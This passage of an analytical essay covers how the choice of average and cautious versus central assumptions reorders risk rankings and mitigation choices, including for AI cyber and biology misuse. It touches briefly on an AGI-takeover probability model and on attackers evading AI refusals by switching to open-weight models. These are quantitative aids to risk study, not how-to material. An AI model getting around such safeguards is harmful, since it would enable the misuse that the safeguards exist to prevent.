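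The two lists were similar, with indoor air pollution first under both rules. In Konisky's averages across projects, outdoor air pollution fell from second under the "highest" rule to fourth under the "average" rule, while lead rose from third to second and food quality from fourth to third. Outdoor air fell furthest among the leading categories because projects had split it up more often than any other problem and given its parts very different ratings. Using only the highest rating favours a category whose parts have widely varying ratings, much as using a 95th percentile favours a hazard with a wide range of possible values.

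This agreement is mildly reassuring about the choice between two ways of combining ratings, but it doesn't test conservative assumptions against central ones, because both rules start from the same ratings. If the projects had all relied on estimates that exaggerated cancer risks, both lists would include the exaggeration and still agree. With only three broad ratings, two problems can both be "high" even when one is a hundred times as dangerous as the other. Konisky also says that merging the problems at a different level of detail would have produced markedly different results.

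A smaller comparison keeps the sizes of the gaps between sites' scores. In *Use of Risk to Resolve Conflicts in Assessing Hazards at Mixed-Waste Sites*, Rechard and Chu describe a ranking system from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, that multiplies the number of people near a waste site by their average exposure and by the toxicity of the waste. They applied it to five Superfund sites and compared the results with scores from the EPA's original Hazard Ranking System and preliminary scores from a revised version. The Sandia scores are base-10 logarithms, so a difference of 1 means a tenfold difference in risk.

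| Site | Sandia score | Sandia order | Original EPA score | Original EPA order | Revised EPA order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunker Hill Mining | 8.9 | 1 | 55.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tyson's Dump | 6.3 | 2 | 67.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hudson River | 5.3 | 3 | 55.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Whitehouse Waste Oil Pits | 5.0 | 4 | 52.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Baxter/Union Pacific | 2.8 | 5 | 37.2 | 5 | 4 |

Rechard and Chu call the changes in order minor, and each version of the EPA's system swapped only one pair of neighbouring sites. But the Sandia scores of the swapped sites were far apart, with Bunker Hill about 400 times as dangerous as Tyson's Dump and Whitehouse about 160 times as dangerous as Baxter. The original EPA system gave Bunker Hill and the Hudson River almost identical scores, although their Sandia scores differed 4,000-fold. An official who saw only the order would not know how much the two systems disagreed about how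 far ahead the first site was.

The comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from caution, because the systems differed in many other ways. For example, the original EPA system based toxicity indirectly on the effects of short exposures, while the Sandia system based it on the effects of long ones. Tyson's Dump scored high in the EPA system partly because it was in a heavily populated area and had documented releases through air, surface water and groundwater. Its Sandia score was based on chemicals leaching from the soil at a high but not extreme rate, and assuming a more extreme rate would have raised the score. Five sites are also too few to show how often rankings change.

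The Sandia system was designed to make different kinds of waste comparable, but it still builds in unequal caution. For chemicals that don't cause cancer, it uses an acceptable daily intake, which toxicologists calculate by dividing a dose with no observed harm by a safety factor. The factor is 10 for long-term studies of people, 100 for good long-term studies of animals, and 1,000 for shorter or poorer animal studies. Two chemicals with the same harmless dose in their studies can therefore appear to differ a hundredfold in toxicity. Some of that gap may be justified, since people may be more sensitive than animals, but the rest makes one chemical look more toxic only because the evidence on it is poorer.

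To put these chemicals on the same scale as carcinogens, the system treats a lifetime at the acceptable intake as equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer. Rechard and Chu suggest that 1 in a million would be more conservative, but this would make every carcinogen look ten times worse compared with every other toxic chemical. The change would make little difference at these five sites, where carcinogens, most often arsenic, dominated the scores. At a site with mostly non-carcinogenic waste, it could lower the score tenfold and move the site down the list.

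## Choosing reasonable central assumptions

An analyst who removes the deliberate caution from an estimate still has to choose a number from the range, and for a poorly understood hazard this choice can matter more than the caution did. Finkel gives the example of a risk with a median of 10 and a "factor of 25" uncertainty, meaning the true value has roughly a 95 percent chance of lying between 0.4 and 250. If the distribution is lognormal, the mode is about 0.75, the mean about 36.5 and the 95th percentile about 141. The 95th percentile is about four times the mean, but the mean is almost fifty times the mode. Two analysts could therefore both use a central estimate, one the mode and the other the mean, and rank the same hazard very differently.

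### What the mode, median and mean are good for

The chemical in the drinking water had twenty equally likely death tolls, with a mode of 1, a median of 2 and a mean of 10. Suppose three people have to guess the true toll, and one guesses the mode, one the median and one the mean.

| Guess | Chance of being exactly right | Average error, in deaths | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mode) | 40% | 9.0 | 588 |
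| 2 (median) | 20% | 8.8 | 571 |
| 10 (mean) | 0% | 13.0 | 507 |

The mode is exactly right most often, the median gives the smallest average absolute error, and the mean gives the smallest average squared error, which penalises large errors heavily. Finkel recommends the mean to anyone who thinks larger errors are worse, such as a newspaper seller who would rather order one copy too many than ninety. That advice is a little too broad, because if every surplus or missing copy costs the same, the seller should order the median.

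A better reason to use the mean for harm is that means can be added across hazards, unlike medians. If a country has twenty independent chemicals like this one, the expected total is 200 deaths a year. Adding up the medians gives 40, and there is less than a 1 percent chance that the true total is that low. The mean is also the better basis for comparing mitigations. The water filters prevent 40 percent of the deaths from this chemical, however many there are, so on average they save 40 percent of the mean, or four lives a year. An analyst who used the median would credit them with only 0.8 and wrongly prefer the road signs, which save one.

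This mistake is easy to make in a risk model because experts usually give their best guess, or mode, for each step. If a model has three independent lognormal factors, each with a sigma of 1, multiplying the three modes gives an answer 90 times lower than the mean. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives an answer 31 times the mean. A simulation that uses the whole range of each input, like that of Murray and colleagues, avoids both errors.

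### The part of the range that nobody has measured

As with Finkel's product of three factors, the mean can depend on values far beyond the data. In his example with a median of 10, almost half of the mean comes from values above the 95th percentile. If a physical limit ruled those values out, the mean would fall from 36.5 to about 20, while the median would only fall from 10 to 9. The mean also depends on how uncertain the experts say they are. If the median stays at 10, reducing the uncertainty factor from 25 to 10 lowers the mean to 19, and increasing it to 50 raises the mean to 68.

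Experts tend to be too confident in their estimates. Finkel cites Henrion and Fischhoff's work on physical constants such as the speed of light, where new estimates tended to fall outside the range that scientists had given for the previous one. Suppose experts report 95 percent intervals that contain the truth only 70 percent of the time. A quantity with a reported sigma of 1 then has a true sigma of about 1.9, and its mean is 6 times the median instead of 1.6 times. Intervals that are too narrow therefore make a poorly understood hazard look smaller than it is, which is the opposite of the bias that Nichols and Zeckhauser complained about.

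An analyst who wants to estimate expected harm still has to use the mean, but she can check how much of it comes from values nobody has observed and how much it changes with a wider range, a narrower range and a firm upper limit. The limit is often obvious. For example, deaths from contaminated drinking water can't exceed the number of people who drink it. If a hazard ranks first in every calculation, its extreme values don't determine its rank. The official should know before she spends money on a hazard if it ranks first only because of the highest 1 percent of values.

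### Averaging rival theories

Nichols and Zeckhauser would also average across rival scientific theories. If a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 10,000 under one theory and zero under an equally likely one, because the dose is below a threshold, they would use 1 in 20,000. Finkel replies that an even chance of the higher risk is not the same as a known risk half that size, just as a coin flip for a loaf of bread is not the same as half a loaf.

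He has four objections. The weights are subjective, so a reviewer's unpublished opinion could determine the official risk. The average often describes something impossible, because no chemical has half a threshold. It can also hide what people want to know, just as a man with his feet in a fireplace and his head in a freezer may have a comfortable average temperature. Finally, averaging rewards creating doubt, so interested parties would keep proposing new theories or reviving old ones, and the agency would have to spend money examining each one.

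Finkel uses dioxin as an example. In November 1987 the EPA proposed lowering its estimate of dioxin's potency by a factor of 17, because the new figure was near the midpoint between the predictions of a linear model and a threshold model. In June 1988 the EPA kept the new figure but justified it instead as consistent with the default estimates of three American agencies. According to Finkel, a panel of outside experts was about to report that lowering the estimate had no clear scientific basis.

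The EPA could not have reached its 17-fold cut by calculating an expected value with equal weights. If the linear model gave the old estimate and had a 50 percent chance of being right, it would contribute half of the old estimate, so the average could fall by a factor of two at most. To justify a 17-fold cut, scientists would have to give the linear model a probability of no more than 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. The case is a good argument against choosing a midpoint without stating the weights, but a weak argument against using expected values.

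An average can also guide a choice when it matches no possible outcome, and Finkel concedes that acting on one may sometimes be efficient in the long run. Suppose a chemical kills either 20 people a year or nobody, with equal probability. Filters would prevent 40 percent of the deaths, so they would save eight lives or none, an average of four. For the same money, a road improvement would certainly save three. The filters would not save exactly four people in either case, but a regulator who faces many such choices will save more lives by picking the option with the higher average.

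She doesn't need an exact weight either. The filters are the better choice if the theory that the chemical is dangerous has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being right, because 0.375 × 8 = 3. If one scientist says 50 percent and another says 80, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. To avoid the half-threshold problem, she should work out what each option would achieve under each theory and then average the results. Averaging the theories first could lead to a limit that is needlessly strict if there is a threshold and too lax if there isn't.

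The objection that an average hides information is harder to answer. Suppose a quick study could show which theory is right. The regulator could then buy filters if the chemical is dangerous and improve the road if it is harmless, saving 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 lives on average instead of 4. She would have no reason to consider paying for the study if she knew only that the chemical kills ten people a year on average, so she needs to see the theories and their weights as well.

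If a theory of zero risk receives 10 percent of the weight, it lowers the average by only 10 percent. With the same weight, a theory that the risk is 100 times as high multiplies the average by almost 11. Averaging therefore gives campaigners who want a higher estimate a stronger reason to promote unlikely theories than it gives companies that want a lower one.

### How the choice of average changed an AI estimate

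*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the type of average used. It was an entry in a competition, run by the charitable funder Future Fund, on the chance that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause a catastrophe. The Future Fund's estimate was 15 percent, and lowering it to 3 percent would have been a major change of mind.

The essay uses six steps from a model Carlsmith published in 2021, all of which must happen for the catastrophe to occur. For the essay, 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened. On average they gave 97 percent for strong incentives to build AGI, 73 percent for safe systems being harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and 57 percent for an AGI with dangerous opportunities gaining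 enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Multiplying the averages for all six steps gives 18.7 percent.

The author then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord developed to estimate how many alien civilisations exist. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent. The headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean of their odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and converts the answer back to a probability.

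The method gives low figures because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give about 1 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent leaves the product where it was. The geometric mean then gives the low products much more influence than an ordinary mean would. Here are six ways of calculating the risk from the same survey:

| Calculation | Risk of catastrophe |
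|---|---|
| Average answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% |
| Average answer for each step, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, then the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Randomly mixed answers multiplied, then the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
| Each person's own six answers multiplied, then the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Randomly mixed answers multiplied, then the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

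Critics objected most to the use of the geometric mean. In about 5 percent of the simulations, the risk was 50 percent or higher. If the simulations show how likely we are to live in safer or more dangerous worlds, as the essay assumes, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent, so the overall risk can't be 1.6 percent. The geometric mean is a reasonable way to combine several people's forecasts on the same question, and its defenders cite tests in which it beat the arithmetic mean. But calculating the expected harm across a set of possible worlds requires the arithmetic mean.

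A second objection is that mixing different people's answers removes real disagreements. If an optimist gives 10 percent for every step and a pessimist gives 99 percent, their overall risks are one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random lowers the average to 2.6 percent, because most of the mixtures contain several of the optimist's low figures. Yet someone who is right about the first step is probably more likely to be right about the others. In the actual survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the arithmetic mean from 9.7 to 17.3 percent.

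The result also depended on a few very low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised the geometric mean to about 7 percent. The six-step structure may itself lower the estimate. If a catastrophe could happen in several independent ways, an analyst would have to combine the chances of each, and uncertainty about one low figure would matter much less.

The essay is right that the spread of opinion deserves as much attention as the average, and that it would be valuable to find out whether the risk is low or high. But it does not show that the expected risk is much lower. If someone compared its 1.6 percent with a biological risk calculated using an arithmetic mean, the choice of average alone could determine which risk ranked higher.

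### Rules for a fair comparison

Many mistakes in earlier comparisons arose because analysts treated two hazards differently without noticing. Analysts can avoid most of these mistakes by checking the following points before ranking anything.

- Use the same summary statistic for every hazard. For expected harm this is the mean, with the range beside it.
- Use the same period. A company that plans to replace a model within a year shouldn't compare one year of fraud with ten years of possible pandemics.
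- Use the same scope. An estimate may cover one company's model or everybody's, one country or the world, novices or all attackers.
- Use the same baseline. Suppose fraud costs $10 billion a year without AI, $15 billion with the models already available and $16 billion after a new release. The uplift is $6 billion compared with no AI, but only $1 billion compared with the existing models. The second figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to release the new model.
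- Assume the same state of safeguards. An AI developer would repeat the mistake of Britain's pandemic planners by testing one dangerous capability with refusals switched off and another with them on.
- Keep value judgements separate. Deaths and dollars belong in different columns until someone openly decides how to trade them off, and any extra weight for large disasters belongs in that later step too.
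- Replace each pessimistic input with a range. If a model assumes that every criminal group will use an AI system, the analyst should ask for a low, a likely and a high figure, with the probability that the truth lies between the extremes.
- List what each estimate leaves out, with a guess at the size and direction of the error, since omissions only cancel if they are about equally large for every hazard.

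The last point also applies to hazards that have no model. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method can handle diffuse risks that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A ranking based on their method would leave these risks out, and a careless reader might conclude that they are small.

These rules are meant to ensure that a difference between two results comes from the hazards, or at least from an error that somebody can find, but they don't make the inputs accurate.

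### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI put much of this into practice in December 2025 with nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks. The work had six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, and settled on nine after several rounds with four cybersecurity experts.
2. Build a model for each one by Murray and colleagues' method. The steps of each attack came from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' tactics.
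3. Estimate the baseline risk with little or no use of AI, from threat reports, past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. The team used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Estimate how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty.
6. Simulate the results, to get a range for the annual damage in dollars.

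All nine models therefore use the same unit, period and baseline, which makes them easier to compare. The fifth step is the weakest, because solving a hacking puzzle is only indirect evidence of what a criminal could do to a company. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator and then gave new estimates (a Delphi study). The team also got estimates from language models playing the part of experts, which was much cheaper for many inputs. One human expert checked the language models' estimates of uplift for implausible values.

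The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Their estimates also diverged more as the test problems became harder. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the language models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates for quantities were often much lower. They consequently predicted a lower total risk than the humans did, with less uncertainty, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the test problems. (The paper calls these low estimates "more conservative", which is the reverse of what the word means in the debate over cancer risks.)

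Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but a ranking has to use the same group's estimates for every scenario. If an analyst used the human figures for one attack and the language models' figures for the other eight, the first attack would look worse only because humans had estimated it.

The simulation handled disagreement among experts better than *'Dissolving' AI Risk* did. It drew all the inputs for a scenario from one expert at a time and then pooled the results, so an optimist's answers stayed together. The mean of the pooled results is the average of the experts' means, so a single very high estimate can raise it a lot. If eight experts expect $10 million of damage and the ninth expects $1 billion, the average is $120 million. An official who is given that average should also be told that the ninth expert accounts for most of it.

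The models indicated that the best AI systems at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They indicated a further significant increase for a future AI system that could reliably solve every problem in the two tests. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the scenarios. AI helped attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though the results for each step varied widely.

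The paper recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and presents the comparisons within and between models as a proof of concept. This is sensible, partly because the models treat the inputs as independent, so they leave out both the extra criminals whom an easier attack would attract and the better defences that companies would build in response. Asking experts for the total damage directly might capture such effects, but each expert might imagine a different scenario, and nobody could tell which step they disagreed about. It would be worth using both methods and investigating any large difference between their estimates.

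### A biology trial with an uncertain result

There is much less evidence on biological risks. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the whole series, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. On individual tasks, AI help seemed to make success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

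The two results point in different directions but don't contradict each other. The completion rates correspond to about four people with AI help and five without, so one more success with AI help would have made the groups almost equal. Even if AI help doubled the true completion rate, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect it. The lack of a clear difference in the trial is therefore not a good reason to enter "no uplift" in a risk model.

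A cautious analyst would enter the top of the interval, an uplift of 2.62 per task, while an analyst using central assumptions would enter the whole range. If the uplift is lognormally distributed, its median is 1.4, its mean is about 1.5, and there is roughly a 15 percent chance that the AI models made novices perform worse. For a single task, the cautious figure is only 1.8 times the mean.

The gap widens if the attack model has several laboratory steps. With three steps, the cautious analyst multiplies the original chance of success by 2.62³, or about 18. The trial's completion rates allow a rough check on that figure. Their ratio is 0.8, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. If the trial's series of tasks is a fair guide to the three steps, an 18-fold uplift is far higher than the trial supports. Even the median of 1.4, when cubed, gives 2.7, close to the top of that interval.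 A central analyst would do better to treat the laboratory work as one step, with an uplift of about 1 to 1.5 and a wide range on either side.

She would also have to check that the figure fits the rest of her comparison. The trial covers novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist. It measures uplift over having no AI model, the same baseline SaferAI used for cyber attacks. If the models in the trial refused some requests, she should assume similar refusals in her cyber estimates.

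Success in a laboratory is only one part of the risk, so the analyst also has to estimate how many people would try and how often their work would lead to an outbreak. Murray and colleagues mention estimates of this kind by Righetti, who asked how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science students able to make a virus as complex as influenza.

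The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 reflects the small number of novices in the trial. It doesn't cover the difference between the models they used and later ones, and there appears to be no published trial of this kind with models from 2026. An analyst who applies the old figure unadjusted to a new model assumes that a year of progress made no difference in the laboratory. Expecting better scores on written biology tests to carry over fully to laboratory work is an equally strong assumption in the other direction.

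Suppose she judges that a newer model's uplift is probably 1.5 times as large, and that this adjustment is itself uncertain, with a sigma of 0.5. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Uplift on a single task | Median | Mean | Top of the 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Newer model | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

The mean rises by about 70 percent, while the cautious figure more than doubles and is now 2.7 times the mean. Part of the cautious figure's increase comes from the greater danger she expects from the newer model, and the rest comes from the lack of a trial. If she compares the cautious figure with a mean for cyber attacks, which have more recent data, biology will move up the list partly because nobody has repeated the trial.

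## How the assumptions reorder mitigations for AI systems

An AI developer rarely has the money or staff to fix every weakness at once, and which mitigations it chooses can depend on whether it uses central or cautious estimates. In the invented example below, one system often causes moderate harm, and another might very rarely cause enormous harm.

### An office agent and a biology assistant

System P is an office agent, an AI system that edits files, sends messages and makes payments for a company. It makes about 20 damaging errors a year, each costing about $1 million. The developer has incident records, so its analyst is fairly confident in both medians and uses a sigma of 0.4 for the number of errors and 0.6 for the cost per error.

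System Q is a biology assistant that a malicious user might exploit. With no incidents to count, the analyst uses median estimates of 10 attempts a year, a 0.01 chance that an attempt produces a usable pathogen, a 0.001 chance that the pathogen then causes an outbreak, and $10 billion of damage if it does. Each estimate has a sigma of 1, so she is 90 percent confident that the true value is within a factor of about five of her median. Multiplying the medians gives one outbreak in 10,000 years, or a long-run average of $1 million of damage a year. The actual damage would be zero in nearly every year, but the sigmas describe her uncertainty about the long-run average, not the variation from year to year.

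The developer can buy one mitigation for each system. Each costs $5 million a year and halves the system's harm.

| Values the analyst uses | Harm that P's mitigation removes per year | Harm that Q's mitigation removes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median of every factor | $10m | $0.5m |
| Mean | $13m | $3.7m |
| 95th percentile of every factor, multiplied | $52m | $360m |
| 95th percentile of total harm | $33m | $13m |

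Only stacking puts Q's mitigation first. The stacked estimate is 4 times the mean for P and almost 100 times the mean for Q, because Q has more factors and each is less certain. The true harm has about a 1 in 90 chance of exceeding that estimate for P, but only a 1 in 2,000 chance for Q. A developer who acted on the stacked figures would spend $5 million to remove $3.7 million of harm on average, and would leave $13 million in place.

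Ranking mitigations by the 95th percentile of total harm keeps them in the right order but can still lead to a bad purchase. Q's mitigation then seems to remove $13 million of harm for $5 million, although on average it removes less than $5 million of harm. Being more cautious about one hazard than the other is also misleading. If the analyst uses the mean for P, because it has good records, and the 95th percentile of total harm for Q, because people fear biological hazards, the two mitigations look equally valuable at about $13 million each.

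### When a wider range changes the order

Suppose a colleague accepts all the medians but thinks each of Q's factors could be wrong by a factor of 12 (a sigma of 1.5) rather than 5.

| Harm per year | System P | System Q, sigma 1 | System Q, sigma 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $20m | $1m | $1m |
| Mean | $26m | $7m | $90m |
| 95th percentile | $66m | $27m | $139m |
| Chance that Q does more harm than P | | 8% | 17% |

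Q's mitigation now removes an average of $45 million of harm a year, against $13 million for P's, but Q is more harmful than P in only 17 percent of cases. The only change is that the colleague is less sure of the inputs. Nobody has found new evidence that Q is dangerous.

If the developer believes the wider ranges and wants to prevent as much harm as possible over many such decisions, it should buy Q's mitigation. The 17 percent is the chance that this choice will look right afterwards. A manager who expects to be judged on a single decision may care about that, but ranking by the more likely case would add $32 million a year in expected harm.

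This result is fragile, because Q's mean overtakes P's only when the sigma of each factor passes about 1.28, which corresponds to an error of a factor of eight. Few experts could say whether their estimate of an event that has never been observed is accurate to within a factor of five or a factor of eight. The result also depends on extreme values. With a sigma of 1.5, three quarters of Q's mean comes from the highest 1 percent of possible values. If the analyst could rule out harm above $1 billion a year, Q's mean would fall to $22 million and P would lead again.

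She can test the ranges by asking the experts how likely Q's long-run harm is to exceed $100 million a year. The wider version implies a 6 percent chance. If the experts think the chance is nearer 1 percent, either the ranges they gave for the individual factors were too wide or the lognormal is the wrong shape.

### Funding both, or buying information

The ranking matters only if the budget is too small for both mitigations. With the wider ranges, both remove more harm on average than they cost, so a developer with $10 million a year should buy both. With the narrower ranges, it should buy only P's mitigation, even if it can afford both, unless it counts the harm from an outbreak as worse than its dollar value.

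The developer could also pay for research. Suppose a perfect study would reveal Q's true long-run harm, and the developer holds the wider ranges and can afford only one mitigation. Without the study, it buys Q's and removes an average of $45 million of harm a year. With the study, it would switch to P's in 86 percent of cases, keep Q's in the rest, and remove an average of $55 million. The study is therefore worth up to about $10 million a year. If the developer can afford both mitigations, the study is worth only about $3 million a year, because it would only save the developer from paying for Q's mitigation when Q turns out to be nearly harmless.

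If the developer buys no mitigation for six months while the study runs, it gives up more than $22 million of expected harm reduction, which is more than the study's benefit over two years. It would do better to buy Q's mitigation immediately and switch if the results are reassuring.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory. They surveyed 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI help would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent.

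Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, but the range of estimates narrowed notably. Some of that narrowing may be due to the forecasters seeing one another's answers rather than to the trial results.

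In a ranking by expected harm, narrowing the uncertainty can matter more than lowering the median. Suppose a trial lowers Q's median by a third and reduces the sigma of each factor from 1.5 to 1.2. The lower median alone would cut Q's mean from $90 million to $60 million, still leaving Q well ahead of P. Together, the two changes would cut the mean to $12 million, putting P first.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a more alarming hypothetical trial, in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. The median forecaster would then put the outbreak risk at 0.7 percent instead of 0.3. In the forecasters' judgement, a fivefold increase in novices' success rate would therefore roughly double the final risk. An analyst who multiplied the final risk by five would be much more pessimistic than these forecasters.

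### A published model like System Q

Righetti (2025) built a real model with a similar structure in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers epidemics started deliberately by a lone attacker or a very small group, and excludes states and non-contagious agents such as anthrax. Righetti estimated how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities and how many would try, then included the chance of an epidemic and its death toll.

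His central estimate is a 0.15 percent chance of such an epidemic each year without advanced AI help. This rises to 1.0 percent if AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan, with no new mitigations. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar estimates, with the median chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

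His central figures are medians from a simulation, and their ranges are very wide. The 90 percent range for the estimate of 2,000 deaths is 146 to 35,000. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its sigma is about 1.7, a little less than the total sigma of 2 in the narrower version of System Q, and its mean is about four times its median. The same is true of the estimate with AI help, so AI adds 12,000 deaths a year if we compare medians but around 50,000 if we compare means.

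Stacking would raise the estimates much further. At the top of Righetti's ranges, the annual chance without AI help is 1.4 percent and an epidemic kills 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives 140,000 deaths a year, four times the 95th percentile from his simulation. The same model can therefore yield 2,000, about 8,000, 35,000 or 140,000 deaths a year, depending on whether one uses the median, the mean, the 95th percentile or a stacked estimate.

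The model also shows how AI might change who the attackers are. Righetti assumes that without AI help, 20 percent of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a virus, compared with 1 percent of 20 million science graduates and 0.1 percent of 200 million others. With AI help, the shares rise to 40, 11 and 1 percent. He also assumes that people with doctorates are more likely to try. His central figures imply that, if the authorities stopped each group equally often, people with doctorates would make about half of the attempts without AI help and a tenth with it.

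### Safeguards and worst-case attackers

A developer that tests a safeguard only against the best attacker it can find will learn where the holes are, but it may badly underestimate what the safeguard is worth. Suppose novices make 90 percent of the attempts to misuse a system and experts make 10 percent. A safeguard stops 80 percent of novices but only 10 percent of experts. A rival measure stops 40 percent of both. (These numbers are invented too.)

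If experts make 10 percent of attempts, the safeguard stops 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73 percent of all attempts, against 40 percent for the rival. If the analyst assumes that every attacker is an expert, the safeguard stops only 10 percent and the rival looks four times as good. If all attempts are equally harmful, the rival is better only when experts make more than 57 percent of them.

An expert's attempt causes more harm on average than a novice's, because experts are more likely to succeed and may do more damage when they do. Let a novice's attempt cause 1 unit of harm on average and an expert's cause *h* units. Per attempt, the safeguard prevents 0.72 + 0.01*h* units and the rival prevents 0.36 + 0.04*h*. They prevent the same amount of harm when *h* is 12.

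| Harm of an expert's attempt compared with a novice's | Share of harm the safeguard prevents | Share of harm the rival prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 73% | 40% |
| 5 times | 55% | 40% |
| 12 times | 40% | 40% |
| 100 times | 16% | 40% |
| Experts only | 10% | 40% |

So the worst-case test gives the right order for some hazards, but the analyst can't know which ones without estimating *h*. In Righetti's model, people with doctorates are less than four times as likely as science graduates to be able to make a virus with AI help. If that were the only difference between the two groups, the safeguard would rank well above the alternative. It would rank below the alternative if the experts' outbreaks also tended to be several times as deadly. For cyber attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped skilled or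 unskilled attackers more, so an analyst would have to estimate the mix separately for each type of attack.

Assuming the worst attacker also makes the hazard look larger, which favors spending more on it, but makes the safeguard look weaker, which favors spending the money elsewhere. So no single assumption about the attacker is cautious for every purpose. A developer making this assumption might conclude that a biology assistant is too dangerous to release and that its safeguard is useless, when the safeguard would prevent most of the harm.

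### Uncertain effectiveness, overlap and cost

How well a mitigation will work is uncertain in advance. If Q's mitigation might prevent anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the harm, with an average of 50, it removes the same expected harm as one certain to prevent half, as long as its effectiveness doesn't depend on how dangerous Q is. But it may well depend on that, since the attackers who could do the most damage are probably the best at getting around safeguards.

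In the wider version of Q, most of the mean comes from the worst 1 percent of cases. If the mitigation prevents only a tenth of the harm in the worst 1 percent and half in all other cases, it removes $18 million a year on average instead of $45 million. If it fails completely in the worst cases, it removes $11 million, and P's mitigation becomes the better purchase.

An attacker may also switch to another system. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests while still answering legitimate ones, and reports huge differences between models. It warns that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if a capable open-weight model, which anyone can download, will answer the same questions. If half of the attackers whom the safeguard stops find such a model and do as well with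 it, the share of attempts the safeguard prevents falls from 73 to about 37 percent. If the rival measure applies whichever model attackers use, as checks on people who order DNA do, it still stops 40 percent and is now slightly better.

When two mitigations work on the same hazard, their effects don't simply add up. The safeguard alone stops 73 percent of attempts and the rival alone stops 40 percent. If they work independently, together they stop 84 percent, so the rival adds only 11 percentage points to the safeguard. But if an expert's attempt does 100 times as much harm as a novice's, the rival adds 34 percentage points of harm prevented, because it deals with the people the safeguard misses.

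The same effect limits how much the developer should spend on a single system. A second mitigation that halved P's remaining harm would remove another $6.5 million a year, which is more than Q's first mitigation removes with the narrower ranges. A third would remove only $3.2 million. If each mitigation costs $5 million, the developer should buy the first two for P but not the third.

Price can also change the order. If Q's mitigation cost $1 million a year instead of $5 million, it would remove $3.70 of harm per dollar with the narrower ranges, compared with $2.60 for P's. A developer with $6 million should buy both, but one with exactly $5 million should still choose P's, because it can't buy part of a mitigation and P's removes more harm in total.

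Few costs for mitigations have been published. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to wider screening by companies that make DNA and RNA to order. It cites £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that the customer has a legitimate reason for the purchase. AI safeguards also burden researchers when models refuse their harmless questions, but SecureBio found that a model can become safer without refusing more legitimate requests.

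### What expert surveys rank

Most hazards have no model like Righetti's, so developers and governments may turn to surveys. The largest recent ranking is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts on 24 risks. For each risk in their own area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new mitigations for AI, and again assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

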